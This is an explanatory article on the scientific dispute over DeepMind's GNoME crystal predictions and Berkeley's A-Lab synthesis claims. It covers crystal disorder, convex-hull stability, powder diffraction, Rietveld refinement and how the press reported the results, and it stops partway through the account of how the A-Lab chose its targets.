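# The dispute over the A-Lab's new compounds and GNoME's predicted crystals

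## How a new crystalline compound is predicted and identified

In November 2023 *Nature* published two papers on the discovery of inorganic crystals, solids such as salts, ceramics, alloys and most battery electrodes. In one, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their machine-learning model GNoME had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. In the other, a group at Berkeley reported that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists disputed both claims. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of the A-Lab's compounds was new, and said they had noticed similar problems in the small part of GNoME's list they had looked at. Much of the disagreement is about how to identify the crystal in a powder, and whether a computed prediction describes a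 crystal that would form in a furnace.

### Order and disorder in a crystal

A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms. Crystallographers describe it by its unit cell, a small box of atoms that repeats side by side in three directions to fill the solid. In table salt, NaCl, the cell is a cube with an edge of 5.64 ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), and sodium and chlorine alternate along every edge. A crystal site is a position in the cell together with all the positions that symmetry makes equivalent to it. NaCl has two sites, one for sodium and one for chlorine. The space group is the complete set of symmetry operations, such as rotations, reflections and shifts, that leave the crystal looking the same. There are 230 space groups, and NaCl's is labelled Fm-3m. Potassium chloride, KCl, has the same arrangement and space group, but its cell is larger, with an edge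 of 6.29 Å.

Composition alone does not determine a crystal's structure. Carbon forms both diamond and graphite, and KCl changes from the rock-salt structure to another at a pressure of about 20,000 atmospheres. Chemists call these alternative forms polymorphs. A phase is a solid with one structure and one composition, and a powder that looks uniform may contain several.

Sodium and potassium can also share a crystal. Between 505 and 657 °C, sodium chloride and potassium chloride form a single phase at every ratio, as *Solid–solid phase equilibria in the NaCl–KCl system* (Anwar, Leitold and Peters, 2020) describes. Chlorine keeps its regular positions, while sodium and potassium share the other site at random, which is called compositional disorder. The mixed crystal is a solid solution with the formula Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, where x can take any value from 0 to 1. Below 505 °C, the equilibrium state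 is two phases, one rich in sodium and one rich in potassium.

Crystallographers describe such a crystal using the unit cell and space group of NaCl, and list the shared site as, say, half sodium and half potassium. Leeman and colleagues point out that this convention breaks the founding assumption of crystallography, since neighbouring cells need not hold the same atoms and the structure repeats only on average. The convention still gives the right diffraction pattern, and the cell edge usually follows Vegard's law, a rule of thumb that the edge changes linearly with composition. By this rule, the edge is about 5.97 Å at x = 0.5.

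If sodium and potassium instead took separate sites in alternating layers, the crystal would have the same composition, NaKCl₂, but an ordered structure. The atoms would sit almost where they do in the solid solution, but shifting one layer onto the next would now put sodium where potassium was, so that shift would no longer be a symmetry operation. Such ordering is common in real crystals, and it lowers the symmetry, enlarges the cell, or does both. For example, two elements alternating on the positions of diamond form the zincblende structure. If two metals then order on zincblende's metal site, the structure becomes chalcopyrite, with a cell twice as large.

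The layered NaKCl₂ is only an illustration, but the comparison between an ordered crystal and a solid solution recurs throughout the dispute. The two crystals would have the same formula and nearly the same atomic positions, but a crystallographer would still count them as different structures. Someone who tries to make the ordered one and gets the random one has made a different material, quite possibly one that other chemists already knew.

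### Computed energies and the convex hull

The large databases of predicted crystals use energies calculated with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method for computing the energy of a given arrangement of atoms. Researchers use these energies to calculate a compound's formation energy, which is the energy of the compound minus the energy of the same atoms as pure elements, divided by the number of atoms. It is usually given in electronvolts per atom (1 eV per atom is about 96 kilojoules per mole of atoms), and competing structures often differ by only a few meV (thousandths of an eV) per atom.

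A negative formation energy means that a compound is more stable than its elements. It may still be less stable than another compound or a mixture of several, which the convex hull is used to check. On a plot of every phase's formation energy against composition, the hull is the line that joins the lowest points in straight segments, bending only upward, with no point below it. If a phase is on the hull, no other phase or mixture of the same overall composition has a lower energy.

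In a simple example, two elements A and B have formation energies of 0 by definition, and their only known compound, AB, has a formation energy of −1.00 eV/atom. Four atoms at the composition of a proposed compound, A₃B, could instead exist as one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A. Half the atoms would then be in AB and half in A, so the average energy would be −0.50 eV/atom, which is the height of the hull at A₃B. A candidate structure at −0.48 eV/atom lies 20 meV/atom above the hull, so it is predicted to be able to lower its energy by breaking up into A and AB. A candidate at −0.53 eV/atom lies 30 meV/atom below the existing hull, so it is predicted to be stable, and the hull is redrawn to include it.

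With more elements the line becomes a surface in several dimensions, but the test is the same. *Climbing the ladder* (2025), a study of copper-lead apatites, gives it as

$$\Delta E_{\text{hull}} = \Delta H_f - \min_{\lambda}\sum_j \lambda_j\,\Delta H_{f,j}$$

where ΔH_f is the candidate's formation energy, the sum runs over competing phases, and the shares λ_j must add up to the candidate's own composition. A computer searches for the mixture with the lowest total. The Materials Project, a public database of such energies, lists the result for each of its crystals as the "energy above hull".

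Whether a compound appears stable therefore depends on which competing phases have already been computed, and a hull with few points can make candidates look more stable than they are. Suppose a database held only A, B and AB, and a user added A₂B at −0.675 eV/atom. The hull at that composition is −0.667 eV/atom, so A₂B would appear stable by 8 meV/atom. If the user then added A₃B at −0.53 eV/atom, the line from A₃B to AB would pass through −0.687 eV/atom at A₂B's composition. A₂B would then lie 12 meV/atom above the hull, even though its own energy had not changed.

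The margins are also small compared with the energies used to calculate them. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (2020) compared the formation energy with the energy of decomposition into competing phases for 85,014 entries in the Materials Project, and found effectively no correlation. A method can therefore reproduce formation energies well and still be poor at distinguishing stable from unstable compounds. DFT also has systematic errors. The Materials Project adjusts its energies element by element to offset them, but can do so only for elements with enough experimental data.

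Even with perfect energies, the hull would describe stability at absolute zero, not at real temperatures. Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams* page describes an example hull as a phase diagram at 0 K and zero pressure. At a real temperature T, the stable state is the one with the lowest Gibbs free energy, G = H − TS, where H is the enthalpy (for a solid at ordinary pressure, nearly the same as its energy) and S is the entropy, which grows with the number of arrangements available to the atoms. *AFLOW-CHULL* (2018), a paper on hull-building software, explains that at zero temperature the entropy term vanishes and only the enthalpy remains. This matters little for an ordered crystal, whose atoms have essentially one arrangement, but it leaves out the stability that a disordered crystal gains from its enormous number of possible arrangements.

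How much credit it deserves is easy to estimate. For a site that two elements share at random in the proportions x and 1 − x, the mixing entropy per shared position is

$$S = -k\,[\,x\ln x + (1-x)\ln(1-x)\,]$$

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0862 meV per kelvin. At x = 0.5 this comes to 0.69k. Multiplied by 1,000 K it lowers the free energy by 60 meV per shared position, or 30 meV per atom in a rock-salt crystal, where half of the atoms sit on the shared site. That equals the whole margin by which the candidate A₃B beat its rivals. Put the other way round, an ordered rock-salt compound whose energy is 20 meV/atom lower than that of its random version loses the advantage at about 670 K, or roughly 400 °C, if mixing entropy is the only thing that separates them. Chemists commonly fire oxide powders several hundred degrees hotter.

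NaCl–KCl shows this effect. In *First Principles Phase Diagram Calculations for the System NaCl-KCl*, Burton and van de Walle computed the energies of 45 ordered arrangements of sodium and potassium on the shared site, and all were higher than the energy of separate NaCl and KCl. A zero-temperature hull would therefore contain only the two pure salts, although they form a single mixed phase at every ratio above 505 °C. When they added the entropy of random mixing, the calculation produced a solid solution, but only above about 1,630 K, compared with a measured 765 K. Including the entropy of the atoms' vibrations as well lowered the calculated temperature to about 930 K. Vibrations have an unusually large effect in this system; earlier work on the similar MgO–CaO system found that they changed the corresponding temperature by less than 10%.

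Researchers can include entropy in a hull calculation. *Data-Driven Prediction of NaCl-Type Entropy-Stabilized Oxide Compositions from First-Principles and Supervised Learning* (2026) considers oxides in which five or more metals share one site, and computes the temperature at which the free energy of the disordered phase first meets the hull of ordered oxides. Builders of the large databases leave this entropy out and compute small ordered cells. DFT requires a definite atom at every position in a repeating cell, so modeling a random site takes a very large cell or many cells, as in the 45 arrangements above. Yet about half of the entries in the main record of published inorganic structures contain some site disorder, according to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026).

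Cooling may not restore the predicted order. Atoms must change places to occupy separate sites, and in a solid they move slowly once the temperature drops. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that a sample quenched from high temperature can keep its disorder. A disordered phase found at room temperature may therefore have been stable only at the furnace's temperature, and another synthesis method may still produce the ordered compound.

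### Powder X-ray diffraction

To find out what has formed, chemists grind the product and measure how the powder scatters X-rays. A crystal contains many sets of parallel planes of atoms. Waves that reflect from one plane travel a slightly different distance from waves that reflect from the next, and the two reinforce each other only when the difference is a whole number of wavelengths. This condition is Bragg's law,

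$$n\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$$

where λ is the wavelength, d the spacing between planes, θ the angle between the beam and the planes, and n a whole number. A powder holds vast numbers of grains in all orientations, so some grains satisfy the condition for every set of planes. The instrument records a row of peaks against the angle 2θ.

The positions of the peaks give the dimensions of the unit cell. With the usual copper source, whose wavelength is 1.54 Å, the strongest peak of NaCl comes from planes 2.82 Å apart and appears at 31.7°. In KCl the same planes are 3.15 Å apart and the peak appears at 28.3°. An equal mixture of the two powders gives both peaks. A solid solution of the two salts in equal parts gives a single peak near 29.9°, and the rest of its pattern looks much like that of either salt with the peaks shifted. Shifted but otherwise familiar peaks are therefore a common sign of a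 solid solution.

The heights of the peaks in an X-ray diffraction pattern depend on which atoms occupy which sites. X-rays scatter from electrons, so elements with similar electron counts are hard to tell apart. KCl is the textbook example. It has the same rock-salt structure as NaCl, in which the heights of some peaks depend on the difference between how strongly the two ions scatter. These peaks appear in NaCl because the sodium ion has 10 electrons and the chloride ion has 18. In KCl they almost disappear, as if every site held the same kind of atom, because the potassium ion also has 18 electrons.

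X-ray diffraction can also miss order when two elements scatter X-rays almost equally. If sodium and potassium formed the layered NaKCl₂, the longer repeat across the layers would produce a new peak near 15°, where the random solid solution has none. This superlattice peak is the direct evidence that two elements occupy separate sites. Its intensity is proportional to the square of the difference in their scattering power. Sodium and potassium differ by eight electrons, so the peak would reach a few per cent of the strongest peak's intensity, which a careful measurement would detect. Iron and cobalt differ by only one electron, and Di Gianluca and colleagues calculated that the superlattice peaks of two predicted alloys containing them would have at most 0.04% of the strongest peak's intensity. Their ordered and disordered models of those alloys fitted the data equally well, and they recorded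 the order as undetermined.

Different structures can give nearly the same pattern for other reasons too. A powder measurement reduces three-dimensional information to a single axis of angle, so two sets of planes with the same spacing produce one peak. Structures that share a framework have their strong peaks in the same places, however the metals are arranged within it. Plate-like grains also tend to lie flat in the sample holder, which makes some peaks too strong and others too weak, so a mismatch in peak height may come from how someone loaded the powder. Leeman and colleagues stress that patterns and structures do not correspond one to one, even under perfect experimental conditions.

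### Rietveld refinement

*The Rietveld method* (Albinati and Willis, 2006) describes Rietveld refinement as fitting the entire profile of the diffraction pattern to a calculated one. This uses much more of the data than matching a few peaks by eye. The analyst first assumes which phases are present and what structure each has. A program then calculates the pattern this model would produce, compares it with the measurement at every step in angle, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Some of the adjustable quantities describe the crystal, such as the cell dimensions, the atomic positions, and the share of each element on a site. Others describe the instrument and the sample, such as the shape of the peaks and the smooth background beneath them.

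Each phase also has a scale factor, which the program uses to calculate its weight fraction, the phase's share of the sample's mass. These fractions normally add up to 100% of the crystalline phases in the model. If the analyst leaves out a phase that is present, the calculation divides its share among the others. It also omits glassy material, which has no sharp peaks. A figure such as 60% target therefore depends on which phases the analyst included.

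The most common summary of a fit is the weighted profile residual,

$$R_{wp} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{obs}}-y_i^{\text{calc}})^2}{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{obs}})^2}}$$

where y_i is the intensity at step i, observed or calculated, and the weight w_i is larger where the measurement is more certain. A perfect match gives zero. *Rietveld refinement guidelines* (1999), which a commission of the International Union of Crystallography drew up for newcomers, cites around 10% as typical for laboratory X-ray data. It also explains that R_wp should approach the value expected from counting noise alone, so that a given percentage can be good for one data set and poor for another.

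A high background can make R_wp low even when the structure is wrong, because the denominator counts all the recorded intensity and a smooth background is easy to fit. Suppose that a scan has 100 steps, that ten of them cover a peak 1,000 counts above the background, and that the model misses the peak by 200 counts at each of those ten steps. With a perfectly fitted background of 10 counts per step, and the usual weights of one over the count, R_wp is 19%. If the background is 1,000 counts per step instead, R_wp falls to 4.3%, although the model still misses the peak by the same amount. The guidelines therefore recommend calculating a second value with the background removed, and they rate a plot of the measured and calculated patterns as far more informative than any R value.

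A good fit also does not rule out other models. The program improves the structure it starts from, so it can stop at a false minimum, where every small change worsens the fit even though a different structure would fit better. The guidelines warn that false minima are more common with powders than with single crystals. The program also lets the user adjust more quantities than the data can support. The guidelines recommend at least three independent observations per structural parameter, and preferably five. Low-symmetry models are especially flexible. An ordered model of NaKCl₂, fitted to data from the random solid solution, would place all the strong peaks correctly. It would also predict a few weak superlattice peaks that are absent from the data, but this mismatch would barely change R_wp.

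Di Gianluca and colleagues hold that powder diffraction can settle whether a compound is compositionally disordered only if an analyst fits both an ordered and a disordered model to the same data. If the two fit about equally well, Leeman and colleagues would choose the one with higher symmetry and fewer adjustable quantities, which is usually the disordered one. This rule sets the burden of proof but does not show that the order is absent. To test for order in pairs like iron and cobalt, an analyst would have to use another technique, such as neutron diffraction, in which scattering power does not follow the electron count.

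### The evidence for a new compound

Leeman and colleagues set out the standard of proof they regard as normal in solid-state chemistry. They are a party to the dispute, but most of the standard follows from the limits of the methods just described.

The measured diffraction pattern has to be compared with the patterns of known phases as well as that of the intended compound, because a known solid may match it equally well. If a chemist heats three elements X, Y and Z to make XYZ, the candidates include the compounds of each pair, other compounds of all three, the unreacted starting materials and likely contaminants. They also include known solid solutions, whose unit-cell dimensions vary with composition and so can shift to fit the pattern. If known phases account for the pattern, there is no need to infer a new one. A claim that a compound is new because its atoms are ordered needs evidence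 of that order.

Chemists need separate evidence of a compound's composition, because a diffraction pattern reveals it only indirectly. Leeman and colleagues note that the American, German and British chemical societies require compositional information for new materials. Most methods of measuring composition identify elements from the X-rays or light they emit. But these methods usually average over a large volume of sample, so they can fail to distinguish a compound from a mixture. An equimolar mixture of NaCl and KCl grains contains sodium, potassium and chlorine in the ratio 1:1:2, the same ratio that NaKCl₂ would have. A chemist who weighs out the ingredients in the right proportions and loses none of them will therefore measure the right overall composition whether or not the intended compound has formed.

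Chemists want a nearly pure sample because, when a sample has a single phase, its average composition is the composition of that phase, and every peak in the diffraction pattern belongs to it. Chemists can often separate a product made in solution from its by-products, but they can seldom separate a powder of mixed oxides, because its components do not dissolve or evaporate selectively. Instead, they usually change the recipe until the impurities disappear. An impure sample can still contain a real new compound, and a well-resolved set of peaks may identify it, but the identification then depends heavily on the fit between the calculated and measured patterns.

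Whether a material counts as "new" is partly a matter of convention. Leeman and colleagues concede that chemists in different fields would disagree on whether a solid solution with x = 0.1 is a different material from one with x = 0.2, or whether silicon with a trace of impurity differs from pure silicon. They ask anyone who claims a new material to state how it relates to known materials and how it differs from them. Di Gianluca and colleagues, who tested predictions of their own choosing, used a stricter rule. They counted a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and no one had reported the compound before.

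### What the databases record and omit

To check whether anyone has reported a compound, chemists usually start with the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of published inorganic crystal structures. It had about 200,000 entries when Leeman and colleagues wrote in 2024, some of them repeat determinations of the same compound. Its entries can record disorder by allowing two elements to share a site. Leeman and colleagues say that the database is missing many known compounds, especially disordered ones, so a chemist who finds nothing there still has to search the journals.

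The Materials Project's *Introduction* describes the project as a US Department of Energy effort to compute the properties of materials in advance and publish them, so that others can find useful materials sooner. It holds DFT calculations for compounds from the ICSD and for hypothetical crystals that no one is known to have made, which it labels "theoretical". The A-Lab drew its targets from entries with that label. The label can be wrong. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that the Materials Project marked the alloy YSnCu as theoretical even though the ICSD has an entry for it.

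The larger gap is that the Materials Project contains no compositionally disordered compounds, as Leeman and colleagues point out. The solid solution Na₀.₅K₀.₅Cl, which chemists have studied for more than a century, could appear there only in an ordered form such as NaKCl₂. With no ICSD entry for that exact arrangement, NaKCl₂ would be labeled "theoretical". A search for theoretical entries near the hull can therefore return ordered versions of familiar disordered materials, and someone choosing a target could not tell this from the label or the energy.

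## November 2023: how GNoME arrived at 2.2 million predicted crystals

GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) was Google DeepMind's attempt to extend these databases with machine learning. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) report that about 20,000 of the 200,000 entries in the ICSD are computationally stable, meaning that DFT places them on the convex hull. They add that computational searches had raised the number of stable crystals to 48,000 by July 2023, largely by substituting similar elements into known crystals. DFT is too slow to run on every conceivable crystal, so researchers had kept to candidates that chemical experience suggested were likely to be stable. The DeepMind team wanted a neural network that could estimate energies quickly, so that they could consider far more candidates, including unfamiliar ones, and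 reserve DFT for the best.

### Candidates from known crystals and from formulas

Merchant and colleagues generated more than a billion candidates by altering known crystals. They started with crystals from the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD), another large collection of DFT energies, using versions of both from the first half of 2021. An older statistical model, fitted to known compounds, gave the probability that one ion could replace another. The team changed the model so that it no longer penalized rare or unseen swaps, and allowed only swaps that produced a composition absent from both databases.

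Swapping every atom of one element for another misses some crystals. For example, a simple perovskite has the formula ABO₃, with one metal on every B position. A double perovskite, A₂BB′O₆, has two metals alternating on those positions, so replacing all of B with B′ cannot produce it. The team therefore introduced symmetry-aware partial substitution, in which a program replaces only some atoms of an element. The program uses the crystal's symmetry to skip replacements that would give the same crystal twice, which limits the number of candidates. Early runs kept only products whose ionic charges balanced, and later runs dropped this requirement. The team attributed 232,477 of its 381,000 stable crystals, or 61%, to partial substitution.

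Every product of partial substitution is an ordered crystal. For example, replacing alternate layers of sodium in table salt with potassium would give the layered NaKCl₂ of the previous section. Judging by Burton and van de Walle's energies, that crystal would probably have failed at the DFT stage. With other pairs of elements, an ordered arrangement can have a lower energy than the competing phases and so pass that stage, even if the atoms would mix at random at the temperature of synthesis.

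The project's other source of candidates was chemical formulas without structures. Chemists usually expect the charges of the ions in a formula to add up to zero, but a strict version of this rule excludes real compounds such as Li₁₅Si₄, so the team loosened it. A network then estimated each candidate's energy from the formula alone. For each formula predicted to be within 50 meV/atom of stability, a program generated 100 random but physically sensible arrangements of the atoms, and DFT calculations adjusted each one to a nearby energy minimum. This technique, ab initio random structure searching, needs no known crystal as a template. It was unreliable for some formulas, with only a few of the 100 arrangements reaching a minimum, and the team could not find out why.

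### Six rounds of prediction and calculation

A graph neural network estimated the energies of the altered crystals. It represents a crystal as a graph in which each atom is a point and a link joins any two atoms less than 4 Å apart. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that encodes its element. In each of three passes, the network updates every atom's numbers using those of the atoms linked to it, and it then converts the result into the crystal's energy. The team trained the first version on about 69,000 crystals from a 2018 copy of the Materials Project. Its estimates differed from the DFT values by 21 meV/atom on average, compared with 28 in earlier work.

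A newly altered crystal still has the dimensions of its parent, which rarely suit the new elements. The team therefore used the network to predict each candidate's energy at 20 volumes, from 80% to 120% of the original, and kept the lowest. They took the median prediction of ten separately trained networks and used the spread among them as a measure of uncertainty. They then compared this energy with those of competing phases and kept any candidate within 50 meV/atom of stability, a generous margin meant to avoid discarding stable crystals. If several candidates shared a composition, only the one with the lowest predicted energy went on to DFT.

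The DFT step moved the atoms and adjusted the cell until the energy stopped falling, using settings close to those of the Materials Project. Every calculation started with the atoms' magnetic moments pointing the same way, because trying other arrangements would have taken too much computation. The team used the new energies to determine which candidates were stable, and added those energies to the training data for the next network. It then made further substitutions in the stable crystals. Machine-learning researchers call this loop active learning, and the team ran it six times.

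Over the six rounds, the average error fell from 21 to 11 meV/atom. The hit rate, the share of predicted-stable candidates that DFT calculations confirmed as stable relative to the Materials Project, rose from under 6% to over 80%. Merchant told Chemistry World that the rate started at about 10%, which fits the paper's first-round range of 3% to 10%, depending on the threshold. For candidates that began as bare formulas, each tested with 100 random starting structures, the hit rate rose from under 3% to 33%. Merchant and colleagues put the hit rate of previous work at 1%.

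To measure the networks' error, the GNoME researchers assigned each composition entirely to either the training set or the test set. A random split would have put different structures of the same compound in both, making the networks look more accurate than they were. The networks also predicted energies well for crystals of five or more elements, although they were trained only on crystals of up to four.

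The hit rate measures agreement between the network and DFT. It does not measure how many of the crystals a chemist could make. The network's errors do not directly put false entries on the list, because DFT supplied the final energy of every crystal there. Riebesell (2025), describing a benchmark for such models, warns that even accurate ones can give many false positives when their predictions lie close to the hull. DFT removed those false positives, but it could not recover the stable crystals that the network had wrongly rejected.

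### Below the earlier hull and on the updated one

Merchant and colleagues compared the new energies with two hulls. The earlier hull contains crystals from previous databases, whose energies the team recalculated with its own settings to make the comparison fair. About 2.2 million GNoME structures lie below this hull. The updated hull also includes the GNoME structures, and 381,000 of them lie on it. About 40,000 older crystals also remain on it, which brings the paper's total to 421,000 stable crystals.

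The compounds A₂B and A₃B from the previous section show how the two counts differ. Both lie below the hull formed by A, B and AB, so both would count towards the 2.2 million. But A₃B displaces A₂B from the updated hull, so only A₃B would count towards the 381,000. A structure can also be displaced by another of the same composition. A second arrangement of A₃B, 10 meV/atom higher in energy, would also lie below the earlier hull, but only the lower-energy arrangement could be on the updated hull.

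By the project's own calculations, about 1.8 million of the 2.2 million structures could lower their energy by turning into something else. Some might form anyway, as diamond does although graphite has lower energy, and the energy difference is sometimes tiny. In August 2024, the team extended the public release, Google DeepMind's *Materials Discovery* (2023), to every material within 1 meV/atom of the hull, which raised the total to more than 520,000.

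The 381,000 are also provisional. GNoME's structures pushed at least 5,000 supposedly stable materials from the Materials Project and the OQMD off the hull, and Merchant and colleagues accept that future discoveries could do the same to theirs. The risk is greatest where few competing phases are known, and some of GNoME's largest gains were among crystals with more than four elements, which had been difficult to find in earlier searches. For four-element crystals, the paper shows that energies relative to competing phases follow much the same distribution as in the Materials Project, which suggests that the new crystals are not on the hull merely because competing phases are missing. The comparison is reassuring about GNoME relative to older databases, but both distributions depend on which phases had already been computed.

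### Recalculation with a second functional

To make DFT practical, researchers approximate part of the energy of the interacting electrons with a formula called a functional. GNoME used PBE, the standard choice for large searches. As a check, the team recalculated some of the crystals with r²SCAN, a newer functional that is generally more accurate but about five times slower. Of GNoME's two- and three-element crystals, 84% remained stable, compared with 90% of the Materials Project's crystals. Of the four-element crystals that the team tested, 86.8% remained stable.

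The r²SCAN check would have revealed if most of GNoME's list depended on a peculiarity of PBE. But both functionals were used to calculate the energy of the same ordered structure at zero temperature, so their agreement doesn't show whether different elements would occupy separate sites in a furnace.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of compound. In the single-author preprint *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, Aduru (2026) analysed the 139,541 recalculated crystals that DeepMind released. Measured against the Materials Project's phases, about 13% were no longer stable with r²SCAN. The figure was 4.0% for four-element alloys and similar metallic compounds with no lanthanides and none of the metals from scandium to zinc, and 30.7% for four-element oxides with a metal from scandium to zinc but no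 lanthanide. Against a larger set of competing phases, the overall figure rose to 25.8%, but DeepMind did not document how it built that set, which may mix energies from different functionals.

Aduru calls this disagreement, not error, because r²SCAN is not always more accurate than PBE. For metallic compounds, earlier comparisons with experiment found functionals of PBE's type about as good. DeepMind also did not state how it chose which crystals to recalculate, and it included too few with five elements for a separate analysis by chemistry. Even so, a chemist choosing an oxide from the list has reason to trust its predicted stability less than the 84% and 86.8% figures would imply.

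The Materials Project used the r²SCAN result to decide which GNoME materials to publish first. Its staff told Ballmer in a thread on the project's forum, *Number of materials in GNoME Explorer*, that they would start with about 119,000 that were also stable in r²SCAN calculations. According to the project's *Database Versions*, the database held 117,000 of them by June 2026, with the rest to follow.

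### The 736 crystals that others had made

The paper's other main check was a comparison with experiments. In January 2023 the team searched the ICSD for crystals that matched GNoME's predictions. After rounding the formulas to whole numbers, they found 4,235 entries with the same composition as a GNoME crystal. Software could read the structures of 4,180 of these, and 736 matched the predicted structure. The chemists who made them had worked independently of GNoME.

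A match of this kind is better evidence than another calculation, because a real crystal turned out to have the structure GNoME had predicted. The strength of the evidence also depends on when the crystal was made. According to the paper's Methods section, 184 of the 736 were new since the project began. The other 552 were presumably already known to experimenters but missing from the databases GNoME started from. Finding those again shows that the search can reach real crystals, but the 184 are closer to true forecasts.

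Merchant and colleagues regard 736 as a lower bound because they required compositions to match. The other 3,400 or so entries had the right rounded formula but failed the structural comparison. An entry can fail because the real crystal is a different polymorph, because its sites are disordered, or only because the software missed the match. These explanations have different implications for GNoME, and the total does not show how many entries each one accounts for.

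A predicted crystal can count as a match even if it simplifies the experimental material's composition. KV₃Se₃, one of the six examples that DeepMind illustrated, contains no oxygen in the predicted version. The experimental study that Merchant and colleagues cite for it gives the general formula AV₃Q₃O_δ, where δ usually denotes a small, variable amount of oxygen.

The 736 matches cannot be used to estimate how often GNoME is right. They are only 0.2% of the 381,000 stable crystals, but nobody had tried to make most of the others. Chemists also mostly publish the compounds they succeed in making, and the ICSD has no entries for failed attempts. To estimate GNoME's success rate, someone would have to choose predictions in advance, try to make all of them and report every result.

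The team also looked at 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project had added since the 2021 copy. GNoME's database contained 2,202 of them, and the structures matched for 91% of those. The Materials Project includes hypothetical crystals as well as known ones, so some of these matches are between the results of two computational searches.

### What counted as a discovery

A crystal was included in the 2.2 million if DFT calculations put the energy of its ordered structure below the earlier hull. It counted as new because the search had looked for compositions missing from the Materials Project and the OQMD. The team did not require that anyone had made the crystal, and did not search the journals for each compound before counting it. Since the Materials Project leaves out disordered crystals, an ordered version of a known solid solution could be counted if its energy was low enough.

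Merchant and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their conclusion. The problems they list as remaining before the predictions can be used include competing polymorphs, vibrations that might make a structure fall apart, configurational entropy (the entropy of disorder described in the previous section), and whether chemists can synthesize the crystals at all. The public release carries a standard disclaimer that the data are "for theoretical modeling only".

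Computational researchers often use "discovery" in this sense, but people who make materials tend to use it differently. Das, a researcher, told Helix (2026) that a discovery was something Das had conceived, worked out how to make, made and validated. By that definition, GNoME's output was a list of candidates, and the discoveries among the 736 belonged to the chemists who had made them.

### DeepMind's announcement and the press

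The paper's abstract called the result an order-of-magnitude expansion in "stable materials known to humanity". Merchant and Cubuk (2023) went further in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, published on DeepMind's website the same day as the paper. They wrote that GNoME had multiplied the number of "technologically viable" materials, but neither the hull nor the paper's checks can establish technological viability. They also described 380,000 of the 2.2 million predictions as "the most stable", which suggests that the rest are merely less stable, whereas they are unstable by the updated hull. In later slides, Aykol (2024), a co-author of the paper, described the 2.2 million more exactly as "stable with respect to Materials Project".

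The post also described the 2.2 million crystals as equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge, a comparison that does not appear in the paper. Merchant and Cubuk show no calculation, but they credit computational searches with 28,000 new materials over the previous decade, and at that rate 2.2 million would take 786 years. The 28,000 is the difference between the 48,000 stable crystals known before GNoME and the 20,000 found by experiment, all of them on the hull. Only 381,000 of GNoME's 2.2 million crystals are on the hull, and finding that many at the same rate would take 136 years.

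Even that rate was out of date. The paper reports that the number of stable crystals from other sources grew from 35,000 to 48,000 between 2021 and 2023. At that pace, 381,000 would take 60 to 70 years. This is still a remarkable amount of computation for one project, but the comparison measures how fast researchers add calculated entries to a database, which is a narrow meaning of "knowledge".

The announcement presented the 736 matches as proof that GNoME's predictions "accurately reflect reality", and did not mention that only 184 were new since the project began. In a press release from Berkeley Lab (2023), Cubuk said that external researchers had "verified" more than 736 of the materials, though he added that the experiments were concurrent and independent. Some reporters missed that they were concurrent. The Independent wrote that outside researchers had tested DeepMind's breakthrough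 by independently creating the 736 materials. Silicon Republic's *DeepMind discovers millions of potential materials using AI* (2023) said that researchers had already used the model to create them. Both articles described a test of GNoME's predictions that had not taken place, since the matches came from a search of existing records.

NDTV put the 800 years in its headline, *Google DeepMind Discovers "800 Years' Worth Of Knowledge"*. Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) was more cautious, calling the 2.2 million materials hypothetical and pointing out that predicted stability does not guarantee that anyone can make a crystal. Martin Burke, a chemist at the University of Illinois, praised the GNoME and A-Lab papers to Chemistry World as a "powerful one–two punch", but said an important limitation of both was that they yielded no new knowledge.

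## November 2023: how the A-Lab chose, made and scored its compounds

GNoME's calculations did not show whether a crystal predicted to be stable would form in a furnace. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built the A-Lab to test this quickly. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* (2023) says that the "A" is deliberately ambiguous, standing for artificial intelligence, automated, accelerated and abstracted, among other things, and that the lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a human.

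Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 intended compounds, or targets, in 17 days. In January 2026 *Nature* replaced the article with an amended version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, which reports 36 successes among 57 targets. The results below are from the original article, which the University of California's eScholarship repository still holds. The details of the cell-volume correction, the training of the refinement software and the individual syntheses come from the amended supplementary information, the edition *Nature* now supplies.

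### Choosing 58 targets

The team started with the October 2022 version of the Materials Project and kept entries labelled "theoretical" that lay on the convex hull or less than 10 meV/atom above it. They dropped compounds of one or two elements, those containing radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, and those in which a metal would need an unusual charge, such as Co⁴⁺. They also kept to families that are easy to handle, such as oxides, phosphates, silicates and chlorides.

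To remove compounds that other chemists had already made, the team deleted every composition that appeared in a handbook of inorganic substances or in synthesis data that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. This left 432 candidates. Because the A-Lab handles samples in open air, the team then kept only the 146 that it calculated would not react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water at 600 to 1,100 °C. It picked 58 of these for which starting materials were readily available.

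Szymanski and colleagues wrote that all 58 targets were new to the A-Lab, meaning that they were absent from the data used to train its recipe software. They also believed that 52 of the targets had no previous synthesis reports. This second claim is much stronger, and it depended on two checks for matching compositions, which they described as "not exhaustive". Chemists often report a solid solution under a general formula such as Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, which a search for the fixed composition NaKCl₂ can miss. The targets were all ordered structures, since the Materials Project contains no others.

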